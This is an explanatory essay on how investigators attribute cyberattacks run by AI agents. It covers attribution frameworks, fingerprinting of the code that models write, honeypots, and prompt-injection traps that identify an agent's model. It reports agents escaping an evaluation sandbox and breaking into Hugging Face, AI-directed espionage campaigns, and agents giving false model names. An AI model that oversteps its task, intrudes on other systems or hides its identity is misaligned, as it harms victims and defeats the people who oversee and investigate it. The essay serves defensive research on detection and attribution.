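# Anonymity and the difficulty of attribution in cyberattacks run by AI

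## What attribution means and what anonymity gives an attacker

In computer security, attribution means finding out who is responsible for an intrusion into a computer or network. Police need to know this before they can arrest anyone, and governments need to know it before they can impose sanctions or retaliate. In several intrusions in 2025 and 2026, software built on language models chose many of the steps, so investigators can no longer always assume, as they long have, that the trail leads to a person at a keyboard.

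### From break-in to accusation

In a typical case, invented here for illustration, an employee of a shipping company opens an emailed invoice in March, and the attachment installs a small program on her computer. An intruder uses the program to collect passwords, moves on to the company's file server, and copies customer contracts over several weeks through a rented server abroad. The employee sees nothing wrong on her screen. In June an administrator notices large transfers at night and calls in investigators, who by November believe they know which group did it. The following spring a government names the group and the state behind it.

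In everyday speech, people would use "attribution" for all four events in this case: the intrusion in March, its detection in June, the identification of the actor in November, and the public attribution in spring. Each gap between these events has its own causes.

An attack may never be detected. Herbert Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out that an investigation usually starts when a computer misbehaves. A compromised computer can keep working normally for its owner while it relays an attack on someone else, and then nobody investigates. Late discovery also makes evidence harder to recover, because investigators have more log entries to search for the two or three that matter, and software updates may have erased others.

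Identification can take further weeks or months, and a government that is confident of the answer may keep it to itself. A public accusation brings demands for proof, which can expose intelligence sources, and for retaliation, which leaders may think unwise given what else is at stake with the accused country.

The share of cyberattacks that are publicly attributed depends on which incidents are counted. ORF America, a think tank in Washington, describes malicious incidents as ubiquitous and public attributions as rare. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, examined 82 incidents from a Council on Foreign Relations list of state-sponsored operations, covering 2016 to early 2018, and found a public attribution for 70 of them, or 85%. Private actors, including security companies and news media, made 48 of those attributions on their own. But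 an incident is unlikely to be on a list of state-sponsored operations unless somebody already suspects a state, so the 85% is a poor guide to how often intrusions in general are attributed.

### Machine, person, responsible party

Lin's main contribution is to split the question "who did it?" into three, which he illustrates with a story. A computer in Arkansas attacks a computer at a US Defense Department site in San Francisco. The Arkansas computer belongs to Karen, an 84-year-old woman, but George has taken it over from a keyboard in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, the Russian security service, who mentioned that a facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

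Attribution to a machine means finding Karen's computer and, behind it, the one in Greece. Attribution to a human intruder means establishing that George was at the keyboard. Traces on the computers cannot prove this by themselves, since someone may have stolen his login. The third kind of attribution is to the party ultimately responsible, and Lin thinks there is a plausible case for Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. More forensic work would not settle which of them is responsible, because the answer depends on what counts as responsibility in law and politics.

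The answer at one level gives clues to the answer at the next but does not establish it. Which level matters depends on what the victim wants to do. To stop files from disappearing, the administrator in San Francisco needs only the address of the attacking machine. A prosecutor needs to identify George. A government that wants to deter the next attack needs to identify the responsible party, because that party can hire someone else to replace George.

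The best-known worked example is the 2013 report by Mandiant, an American security company, on a group it called APT1. Mandiant traced the group's servers and internet addresses, many of them in Shanghai, and built profiles of individual hackers, though it was much less sure of their real names than of their online identities. It tied the operation with high confidence to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant conceded one alternative, that a secret organisation of Chinese speakers might have run the same kind of campaign for years just outside the unit's gates.

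### The Q Model

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, 2014) sorts the questions involved in attribution, rather than the possible answers as Lin does, into three layers called the Q Model. On the tactical layer, forensic specialists ask how the intrusion worked, including how the intruder got in, what code ran, and which servers issued the commands. On the operational layer, analysts ask what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker could have mounted it, and they test competing hypotheses against the technical findings and the political context. On the strategic layer, senior officials ask who was behind the attack and why, and they should also check the analysts' conclusions for weak assumptions. The work can start on any layer. For example, an intelligence source sometimes warns of an intrusion before any technical sign of it appears.

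Attribution tends to become less certain as the questions move from technical details to motive and responsibility. Investigators can establish from log files how a program entered a network, but they can rarely learn the motive from its code. In the Moonlight Maze case, a long espionage campaign against American government agencies and universities that came to light in 1998, a military task force supplemented the digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which it used to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. The task force needed this wider evidence to attribute the campaign to the Russian government, which it did with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty.

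They argued that investigators reduce uncertainty by degrees rather than simply solving or failing to solve an attribution. How far they can reduce it depends on the time and skill available and on how careful the attacker was. The wording of a conclusion should show how much doubt remains, as American intelligence agencies try to do by grading their confidence as high, moderate or low. How much doubt a government can tolerate depends on what it plans to do next. Lin expects it to want more confidence before a military strike than before a diplomatic protest.

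Grindal and colleagues object that the Q Model is hardly a model in the social-science sense and is more a picture of Rid and Buchanan's ideas. The objection seems fair, since the Q Model offers no way to calculate how likely a given attribution is to be right, and Rid and Buchanan doubt that any routine could. It is useful because it shows where a confident technical finding stops and judgement begins.

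### When the operator is an AI agent

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes a command, other software executes it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one, so the agent can take many actions without a person choosing each one. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, passes back their output and controls execution. The operator of an intrusion is whoever or whatever chooses the actions, which can be an agent. The sponsor, if there is one, is the state, company or group the operator acts for. An AI-run campaign is a series of linked intrusions in which an agent chooses most of the actions, regardless of who started it.

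Such campaigns can arise in three situations. In the most familiar, people direct the AI. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group built an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and a lone attacker combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

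An AI can also exceed its task during a developer's test or in ordinary deployment. In 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that it came from OpenAI. OpenAI had separately noticed anomalies in its evaluation, and the source became clear when the two investigations connected.

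The remaining possibility is a misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, acting without a sponsor and perhaps on computers that nobody supervises. Chocron and colleagues mention the Hugging Face intrusion in connection with such rogue systems, but it fits better with agents that exceed their task, since OpenAI had set up the evaluation and could be held accountable for it.

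Lin's three levels come out differently in each situation.

| Situation | Machine | Human operator | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| People direct the AI | Yes | Yes, in the sense of the person who set the agent to work | Yes: that person or a sponsor |
| The AI exceeds its task | Yes | No: people started the agent, but nobody chose the intrusion | Probably the developer or deployer, as a matter of law and policy |
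| A misaligned AI acts for itself | Yes | No | Perhaps nobody |

There is always a machine to identify, because the agent and its model must run on some hardware. The older vocabulary fits less well in the middle column, the perpetrator. Lin did allow in 2016 that the perpetrator might be a program running autonomously, though he pictured one that someone had set to do so. The abstract of the journal version of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes the perpetrator as "often" a human being, which leaves open the possibility that it is a machine.

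In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) set out a way to attribute attacks by states' autonomous cyber weapons without identifying a person at the keyboard. They ask which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Outsiders may still not know the answers. Malik and colleagues rate the technical evidence as strong for Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, but no public record names the unit that authorised its use. Their scheme also assumes a chain of command, which an agent that has escaped from a company's test does not have.

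One of Lin's comparisons fits that agent better. If a warship of the fictional state of Elbonia fires a missile at an American ship in peacetime, the United States holds Elbonia responsible, and it is up to Elbonia to show that the captain acted on his own. Governments accept that presumption for navies. Lin found it unclear how to apply it to cyber incidents, and the same difficulty arises in a new form when a company's software goes further than anyone asked. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers.

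If a misaligned AI with no sponsor carries out an attack, investigators may find no responsible owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises this possibility for autonomous agents in general. A court might find whoever trained the model negligent, but they did not pick the target, and threatening to punish them would not necessarily restrain the AI.

### Delay, misdirection and immunity

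AI agents have no inherent advantage over people in hiding. Chocron and colleagues observe that agents use many of the same accounts and networks as people and leave many of the same records. When anonymity does hold, it can give an attacker three things, whether a person or a machine runs the attack.

One advantage anonymity gives an attacker is delay. In Lin's summary, the hard part of attribution is doing it promptly and with high confidence. In the meantime defenders can block the attacking machines, but the attacker may have others. Delay also narrows what a victim state may lawfully do, because force used long after an attack looks less like self-defence and more like a new attack. Leaders under public pressure to respond may settle for a weaker judgement than they would like, and a hurried attribution is more likely to be wrong.

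A wrong attribution can help the attacker by sending the blame elsewhere, even when nobody has planted false evidence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* presents a mathematical model in which several potential attackers face one defender, who sees only a noisy signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the economist Sandeep Baliga says that if the United States expects attacks from Russia, then China or even France could hack the United States and Russia would probably get the blame. The model deals with attackers who weigh the risk of retaliation. An AI that nobody had thought to suspect might escape blame in the same way, but the model doesn't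 establish this.

The last advantage is immunity from deterrence. A threatened penalty deters roughly in proportion to the chance that it falls on the right party, so an attacker that faces a loss of 100 and a one-in-five chance of correct attribution has an expected loss of 20. But this immunity is limited, because punishment is only one way to prevent harm. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* also lists denial through good defences, economic and political entanglement, and norms, and finds that only punishment depends heavily on attribution. An attacker also cannot count on staying hidden. Rid and Buchanan note that a single mistake may expose an operation, and Lin bases the possibility of deterrence on that risk. If the attacker is a misaligned AI without a sponsor, investigators might identify it perfectly and still find no government to sanction and no person to arrest. Anonymity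 would then add little to its immunity.

How much of this an AI could obtain in practice is an empirical question. Would investigators notice that the operator was a machine, and could they identify the model? How long would they need to trace it to a company, an account or a server, and who holds the records they would need? Would they blame people or a state instead, and could that mistake lead to armed conflict? If an AI did try to gain power against human resistance, would a few weeks or months of anonymity change the outcome?

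## The evidence investigators use, and what changes when the operator is a machine

No intrusion leaves evidence as reliable as a fingerprint, because internet addresses change hands and intruders can borrow one another's programs, so investigators combine several kinds of evidence. In *Stateless Attribution*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) group this evidence into technical traces, political context and intelligence, and warn that few clues settle a case alone. Some of the evidence comes from the attacker's machines, which an AI agent still needs, and some comes from the habits of human operators, many of which disappear when an agent runs the attack.

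### Servers and addresses

Intruders usually send their commands through machines they have rented or broken into, and defenders can find the addresses of these machines in network records. The addresses show which machines took part and can connect two intrusions that used the same ones. They are much weaker evidence of who gave the commands, since the last visible machine often belongs to a bystander, like Karen in Lin's story. In the 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, the traffic came from millions of addresses around the world.

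In 2014 intruders stole and leaked internal data from Sony Pictures. They sent their commands through hijacked mail, gaming and university computers in the United States, Taiwan, Indonesia, India and China, and these locations did not point to any particular country. But they also used addresses linked to North Korean businesses, which Davis and colleagues call "sloppy". That December the American president publicly blamed North Korea.

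Most of this kind of evidence remains available when an AI agent is the operator, because the agent's commands still have to travel over a network from hardware that somebody owns or rents. If the agent relies on a commercial model, the provider may hold further records. The lapse that helped Sony's investigators may become rarer, because correctly configured software probably connects from the wrong address less often than a tired person does. But if the person who sets up the agent gets an address wrong, the agent may repeat the error in every intrusion.

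### Malware and the style of its code

Investigators can use the programs that intruders leave behind to learn what the intruders did, and to link one case to another, because programmers reuse their work. In February 2016 thieves used false payment instructions to try to take $951 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. The money they moved included $81 million that largely disappeared. Analysts linked a function in the malware, called "wipe-out", to malware from other attacks, including the one on Sony, although the motive suggested ordinary criminals. Private investigators concluded that at least three intruders had been in the bank's systems, and that one of them had used malware associated with Lazarus, the group that security companies had connected with the Sony attack.

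Such a match shows that two programs have a common source, though one group may have copied the other's code. Investigators can still find a match if an AI agent uses a group's existing programs. But if a model writes new programs for each intrusion, they may have nothing to match and have to rely on how the code is written.

Code stylometry identifies programmers by the style of their code. Researchers turn each program into measurements, such as the length of its variable names, the number of comments, the layout, and the nesting of its statements. They train a classifier on programs by known authors, and the classifier then assigns an unfamiliar program to the author whose style it most resembles. In 2015 Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried this on entries to Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Among 1,600 programmers, their classifier picked the right one 92% of the time, according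 to the survey of earlier work in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025). By 2021 another team had reached the same accuracy with 8,903 programmers.

Contest entries are an easy case for the method because each has a single author and the researchers have the source code. Malware often reaches investigators in compiled form, which lowers accuracy, though it remains well above chance. The classifiers are also easy to fool. Bisztray and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which deliberate changes to the code misled two leading classifiers in 99% of attempts. More data does not necessarily help. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) found only a weak correlation (0.17) between the number of samples per programmer and accuracy, and found that distinctive style and longer snippets mattered more.

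Since 2025 researchers have asked the same question about language models. Bisztray and colleagues gave 4,000 programming tasks to eight models, collected 32,000 C programs, and trained classifiers on 80% of them. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, gave 250 larger tasks to twenty models, ten times each. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, took 2,869 exercises from LeetCode, a website for interview practice, and held back 228 of them for the test, so the classifier had never seen a solution to those problems.

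| Study | Programs collected | Models to choose among | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues | 32,000 in C | 2, both from OpenAI | 97.6% |
| | | 5, from different companies | 95.4% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | 50,000 in JavaScript | 5, all from OpenAI | 95.8% |
| | | 20 | 86% or 88.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 91,804 in C, Go, Java and Python | 4 | 92.7% without comments, 98.4% with |

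A random guess among twenty models would be right 5% of the time, so the code clearly contains evidence of which model wrote it. (For that row, Tihanyi and colleagues give 88.5% in their summary and 86% in their detailed results.) A good deal of that evidence is in the comments. When Bisztray's team removed them, one standard classifier's accuracy at choosing among five models fell from 92.7% to 85.5%. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on wording. After an automatic tool had shortened all the variable names, the JavaScript classifier still picked the right model out of twenty 84% of the time. Tihanyi's team attributes this to the way each model organises the flow of data through a program.

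An investigator should expect much lower accuracy. All three studies gave the classifier a fixed list of models, so it would attribute a program by an unlisted model to one on the list. The exercises also resembled one another. When Guo and colleagues trained their classifier on C, Go and Java and then tested it on Python without comments, accuracy dropped to 69.7%. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled 2 million examples, with code from 77 models, and tested a range of detectors on distinguishing human from machine code and identifying the model family behind it. They judged performance "far below practical usability", particularly when the kind of code changed, when a person and a model had written it together, or when someone had shaped the output to look human. Malware found on a victim's server is likely to meet at least one of those conditions, so their verdict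 is a better guide to an investigation than the table's high figures.

Analysts also cannot simply ask a chatbot whether it wrote the code. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) showed five commercial models one program at a time and asked each model whether it had written it. Their balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing scores 50%. When asked to pick their own program from a pair, most models tended to choose the longer one. A trained classifier could still tell most pairs apart after the researchers had removed comments and standardised names, so the code contained information that the models did not use.

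Caliskan-Islam's team sought to identify individual people among 1,600 programmers. Even a perfect match among twenty models would identify only a product, and a popular product may have millions of users.

### Hours, language and mistakes

Compilers and servers record times, which over several months can show when the attacker's working day starts and ends, and so suggest a time zone. Timestamps can also link attacks. After the 2016 break-in at the Democratic National Committee, investigators found identical timestamps in code from that attack and from several attacks on diplomatic organisations. Stray words in code can also hint at who wrote it, but they can be ambiguous. The Stuxnet worm contained the string "myrtus", which some experts took as a biblical allusion and so a sign of Israeli authorship, while others read it as "my remote terminal units", a reference to industrial equipment.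 Attackers can also forge times and plant foreign words.

An agent can work through the night and over public holidays, and write in any language it is told to use, so its activity is weak evidence of where its operator lives. The people behind an attack still leave traces in the steps they carry out themselves. *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026), a trade-press article in Security Boulevard, summarises Anthropic's finding that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the Claude Code espionage campaign and that people stepped in at only a handful of decision points.

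Analysts could once infer an attacker's working hours from hundreds of keyboard sessions, but they may now have only a handful of human decisions. Five actions at random times of day would all fall within some eight-hour stretch about 6% of the time. With fifty actions, such a coincidence is practically impossible. Even a genuine eight-hour stretch fits the office hours of several time zones.

### Targets and apparent motive

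Stuxnet is also the standard example of reasoning from motive. Few governments both wanted to damage Iran's centrifuges and could do it. The worm exploited several zero-days, flaws the software's makers did not yet know about, and at the time analysts expected only the most capable attackers to have so many. The press widely blamed the United States and Israel, and American officials later leaked information that supported this.

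Motive helps investigators narrow a list of suspects more than it helps them choose from it, since several parties may gain from the same attack. It can also mislead them. When hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in 2015, Islamic State seemed a plausible culprit, and the hackers planted slogans to support that impression, but investigators later blamed a group linked to Russia.

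When people direct an AI agent, they still choose its targets for their own reasons, so motive remains almost as useful as evidence. It fails when nobody wanted the intrusion. Suppose an agent trying to finish a test breaks into a hospital supplier because the supplier's server holds something useful for the task. Investigators who ask who would gain from harming the supplier might list its competitors, extortionists and perhaps a hostile state, all of whom would be innocent. A misaligned AI would pose the same problem, because its aims might not resemble those of any of the usual suspects.

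### Intelligence from the attacker's side

A government that already monitors the network an attacker uses may see the attack leave that network as well as arrive at its target. It may also intercept messages between the attackers about the operation, or hear about it from a human source. Such evidence bears directly on the attackers' intent and sponsor, while forensic work on the victim's computers reveals little about either. It helped the Moonlight Maze task force.

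Outsiders usually cannot check evidence from intelligence agencies. In March 2017, a year after the Bangladesh theft, American intelligence officials suggested that North Korea had been involved. This agreed with what private investigators had found in the malware, but the officials published no evidence. Few countries have strong intelligence capabilities of this kind. Davis and colleagues add that some private companies may come close to the weaker intelligence services, because antivirus products and telecommunications networks routinely collect large amounts of data.

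A state team that uses an AI agent still has superiors, a budget and orders, and people still talk about these things. One person working with an AI has fewer colleagues whom a spy agency could recruit or whose messages it could intercept. If a misaligned AI acted without a sponsor, there would be no human conversation about the attack to intercept. The nearest equivalent would be the agent's logs, which would contain its commands and the text the model produced between them. Investigators might learn more about the attack's purpose from these logs than from most intercepted calls, but they would first have to find the machine that holds them.

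### VoidLink and the inference from sophistication

Analysts have also used an attack's sophistication as evidence of who was behind it. Elaborate malware suggested a state, because it took a team of skilled programmers many months to write and few other organisations would pay for that. A case from the winter of 2025–26 undermines the assumption that it still takes that much work.

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a set of malicious programs for Linux computers, with modules for exploring cloud systems and hiding from their administrators. The analysts first took it for a larger development effort by an advanced actor. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) adds that they initially thought it was probably the product of several people working together for months. According to Cybersecurity Help's *VoidLink malware likely built by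 a single developer using AI*, a short news item, the initial assessment pointed to highly skilled Chinese speakers. The analysts first inferred a well-resourced team. None of these accounts mentions an initial attribution to a state, so a reader who held the traditional view would have had to infer state involvement.

Then the analysts found an open directory on the developer's server containing source code, planning documents, and helper files from TRAE SOLO, an AI programming assistant. The documents described three teams, with coding rules, deadlines and more than 30 weeks of planned work. This fit the first impression, but Check Point Research had seen VoidLink grow far faster than the plan allowed. The earliest planning document was dated 27 November 2025, and a test file dated 4 December showed that the software already worked and had more than 88,000 lines. The documents also looked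 like the output of a language model. As a check, the analysts gave the same specifications to a model in the same programming environment, and it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content.

They revised their conclusion to say that a single person had likely directed an AI that wrote almost all of the code. The evidence for the AI's role and for the speed is strong. The evidence for one person is more indirect, because the files show how the code was developed but not how many people were involved. The January report therefore says "likely", but the later digest omits the word.

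VoidLink also shows how AI can change the other evidence in code. The developer apparently gave the model a small existing program as a starting point, and the model rewrote it completely, which could remove the shared passages that analysts match. The code followed the written rules so closely that much of its style came from them, although the choice of model still had some effect. But the AI also left a dated and unusually thorough record of the project, in Chinese, which few malware authors would bother to keep. Investigators saw this record only because the developer made a mistake. Check Point Research asks how many other sophisticated tools people have built with AI without leaving such a trace. Nobody can tell from the cases that come to light, because those are the ones in which someone made a mistake.

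Well-made malware is therefore weaker evidence of a large organisation or a state than it used to be. It is still evidence of skill, since Check Point thinks VoidLink's developer was capable and that AI multiplied what that person could do. The case is also no reason to suspect states less, because they can use the same tools, as the Claude Code campaign suggests. Some forms of sophistication may remain hard to achieve. The attack on Ukraine's power grid required specialised knowledge of the target, which is one reason many observers blamed Russia, and VoidLink does not show that a lone developer with an AI could acquire such knowledge.

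### Combining the evidence

A calculation with invented numbers shows the combined effect of these losses. Suppose investigators suspect a group, A, and put the odds of its guilt at 1:4, a probability of 20%, before looking at the technical evidence. They then find malware that A often uses, a coding style like A's, and activity during A's working hours.

The weight of each finding is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if A did it divided by its probability if someone else did. If A uses this malware in 60% of its intrusions and other attackers use it in 6% of theirs, the ratio is 10. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratios:

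odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Now suppose that attackers of all kinds rely on the same AI agents. If 30% of the others would leave malware like this, the first ratio falls from 10 to 2. The coding style is now mostly the model's, so it hardly distinguishes A from other attackers. An agent that runs around the clock is active during A's working hours no matter who launched it, so the third finding has a ratio of 1 and carries no information.

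| Finding | Ratio with human operators | Ratio with shared AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 10 | 2 |
| Coding style | 5 | 1.5 |
| Working hours | 4 | 1 |
| Odds, starting from 1:4 | 50:1 | 0.75:1 |
| Probability that A did it | 98% | 43% |

In the first case, most governments would feel able to name A. In the second, A is a stronger suspect than before, but someone else is still more likely to have been responsible. The conclusion now depends heavily on the suspicion investigators started with, so if that suspicion was a prejudice, the evidence does little to correct it.

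Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent given who did it. Among A's intrusions, knowing that A's malware was present must not change the chance of seeing A's style, and the same must hold among everyone else's intrusions. These conditions often fail in practice. Anyone who copies A's malware also copies the style in which A wrote it, so the second finding may repeat the first. If it adds nothing, its ratio is 1 instead of 5, and the odds fall from 50:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91%. An intruder who wants to frame A can produce all three findings at once. Separate reports by several security companies may also amount to a single finding if the companies worked from the same samples.

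AI agents make the problem worse because the choice of agent alone can determine the code, the style and the hours. If the style in the second column adds no evidence beyond the malware, the odds fall from 0.75:1 to 0.5:1, a probability of 33%.

The ratios are estimates, and the result is sensitive to them. Halving all three in the first column lowers the odds from 50:1 to 6.25:1, or a probability of 86%. This is one reason to share Rid and Buchanan's doubt that any routine could calculate an attribution. Evidence that does not depend on style or shared tools, such as an intercepted order or an account record tying the agent to A, could make up for the loss. If such a finding were fifty times more likely if A were guilty than if A were not, it would raise the odds from 0.75:1 to 37.5:1, or a probability of 97%.

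## Recognising an AI operator and identifying its model

The commands in an intrusion can come from a person, a script that repeats fixed steps, or an AI agent. If investigators mistake an agent for a person, they may look for working hours and motives that don't exist. If they recognise an agent, they can then ask which model and harness it used.

Most research on both questions uses honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, explain that analysts can treat almost everything recorded on a decoy as an attack, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to log in to one. On a working network, analysts have to find a few hostile actions among huge numbers of ordinary log entries.

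### Person, script or agent

In late 2024 Palisade Research put a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server, on the internet to look for AI agents among its attackers (Reworr and Volkov, 2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). The server accepted logins over SSH, a common way to control a computer remotely by typing commands. The researchers ran it at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it domain names that suggested government or defence systems, and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

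Palisade used two tests to recognise AI agents. The first was a prompt injection, which is text planted so that a language model will treat it as an instruction. Palisade put it in the login message, the output of common commands and some files. One version told any language model reading it to enter the command "cat8193" before doing anything else, and another asked for the name of the first US president as a key. An ordinary script cannot understand such a request, but a person can, so the second test was how fast the reply came. A person needs time to read the request and type an answer, while agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds in Palisade's trials.

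The two tests have to be used together. Most ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed can only tell machines from people, and the planted text is needed to tell agents from scripts.

In about three months the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential AI agents. These eight were only "potential" agents because all they had done was respond to the planted text. In one session the median response took 1.7 seconds, which fits an agent. In another the attacker often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had followed the instructions. A later copy of the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, gives totals up to December 2025: 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents, and 3 that passed both tests. The 14 are attempts, and they came from only seven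 addresses.

The numbers may be so small because few attackers used agents against random servers at the time. This is plausible for 2024, but the ratio of about one in a million exaggerates how rare such attackers were, because it counts interactions rather than attackers. A script may try thousands of passwords, and a single address accounted for 156,368 of the interactions on the later dashboard.

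Agents may also have attacked other systems. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that a public SSH server would miss attackers who target better-protected systems, and Bridges and colleagues say that most studies with live honeypots attract large volumes of unsophisticated traffic. A person who had an AI write a script or asked a chatbot for advice between commands would not count as an agent.

Alternatively, AI agents may have reached the honeypot and ignored the planted text, which has probably become more likely. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) tested the same style of injection on five newer models. The text asked each agent to report its model's name. In 30 runs, no agent gave its real one, and every agent identified the text as a prompt injection. The agents did send 27 replies that were empty or gave a made-up name, and a defender could still have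 inferred that something on the other end understood English. But 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could assess ended with the agent calling the machine a honeypot or a trap because of the injection.

The count of eight may include people, and nobody knows how many agents it missed, so the true number of agents could be lower or higher.

### Tempo, writing and false alarms

The security vendor LimaCharlie says an agent acts faster than a person and slower than a script, with irregular pauses while the model works out its next step. The description is sensible, but LimaCharlie gives no error rates for it, and Reworr and Volkov give none for their 1.7-second threshold.

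A fixed threshold also becomes less reliable over time. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues report in detail, the model Kimi-K3 left gaps of three to nine seconds between the texts it submitted to a decoy. It would look like a person by Palisade's threshold. Yet it produced one paragraph of about 60 words in under nine seconds, or around 400 words a minute, which is far faster than people can compose. Response time is more informative when analysts compare it with the amount of new text, although a person could get the same result by pasting prepared text.

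Attacks through a web browser leave more detailed traces. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with human users on a specially built website, where they booked flights, shopped and took part in a forum. The agents' typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished them from people and from one another. The technical details that a browser reveals about itself were less useful, because several agents shared them. However, the tasks were harmless, and the site recorded every movement, which few victims' sites do.

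An AI agent detected on a network may also be harmless. The security company Sophos describes a coding agent that tried to download Python from its official website. The agent used a Windows tool that intruders often misuse, and Sophos's software blocked the attempt. Ten minutes later the agent tried several variations and then a different tool. Analysts used to see such a change of approach as a sign of an active human adversary rather than a simple script, but it may now come from an employee's AI assistant trying to finish a task.

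Investigators may also have text to examine, such as a ransom note, a phishing email or the comments in a program. An AI-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a passage. Its error rate depends heavily on the kind of text, so a rate measured on student essays would be a poor guide to ransom notes. Most of what an intruder types is also too short and formulaic to have much style. The closest evidence comes from software. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied how to tell five coding agents apart in 33,580 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Deciding whether a person or a machine wrote something is a different task, and the detectors that Orel and colleagues tested on code did poorly at it.

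Even a good detector has limited use for searching through traffic. Suppose it recognises 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, and an agent is behind one session in 10,000. Among a million sessions, it would flag 95 of the 100 agents along with about 10,000 scripts and people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The same detector would be valuable in a single case where investigators already put the probability of an agent at 50%, because a positive result would raise it to 99%.

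Decoys can reduce false alarms because ordinary users have no reason to touch them. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* describes fake credentials and similar bait designed for language models, and most of its techniques need no prompt injection.

### What a shibboleth trap records

To identify the model, Pasquini and colleagues designed decoy services that agents must write to in order to achieve their goals. They call these shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which the pronunciation of "shibboleth" revealed where a speaker came from.

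The model and its harness run on the attacker's side, so the defender sees only the requests that reach the decoy and the commands the agent executes on it. The defender cannot query the model or read the text it produces between commands. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, identified the model and harness in one campaign, but only because the attacker had left session logs exposed.

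Pasquini and colleagues call each point where the agent has to supply something a gate. A login field is a gate, and so is a form that asks why a change is needed. Some gates reveal more than others, and they define a gate's discriminative power as

δ(g) = average of TV(g(A), g(B)) over all pairs of different configurations A and B

A configuration is a model together with its harness. TV is the total variation distance between the inputs that the two configurations supply to the gate. It is 0 if they give the same answers equally often and 1 if their answers never overlap. For example, if one agent enters the username "admin" 80% of the time, another enters it 30% of the time, and both otherwise enter "root", the distance is 0.5. If the two agents were equally likely beforehand, a defender who saw one login could pick the right one 75% of the time.

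A declarative gate requires the agent to name its model. One trap poses as a server holding the access keys for a set of electrical substations. It uses MCP, a common protocol for connecting AI agents to tools, and opens a session only after the caller states which model it runs on. Because the request looks like a normal part of the protocol, agents tend to comply. In a direct comparison on five models, this gate obtained the model's real name in 14 of 15 runs.

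But agents also give many false names, even when nobody has told them to. Pasquini and colleagues counted the declarations to three traps:

| What the agent declared during a run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Any name at all | 95% |
| Its true name at some point | 89% |
| At least one false name | 32% |
| Both its true name and a false one | 25% |
| Only false names | 7% |

Most of the false names were placeholders or the names of models no longer in service. Of the 15 models tested, 13 falsely claimed at least once to be a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that such names are common in training data, or that some models were partly trained on the output of others. In one run, Grok-4.6 attempted 123 handshakes under 69 different spellings and gave its true name once.

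To filter out false names, the researchers drew up a blacklist of common ones before the evaluation and accepted the first valid name not on it. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, whereas taking the very first name would have done so in 76%.

A behavioural gate collects samples of an agent's writing. After connecting to the MCP trap, the agent must submit an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change before it receives the keys. The trap rejects texts shorter than 80 characters and exact repetitions. The classifier then extracts every sequence of two to five characters from the words, so "deploy" yields "de", "ep", "dep", "eplo" and so on. It gives more weight to sequences that are rare in other texts and averages the results over everything the agent wrote in the run. The resulting long list of numbers, f, serves as the run's fingerprint.

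For each known model m, the defender holds a template T(m), the average fingerprint of earlier simulated attacks with that model. The classifier subtracts the overall average μ from both and chooses

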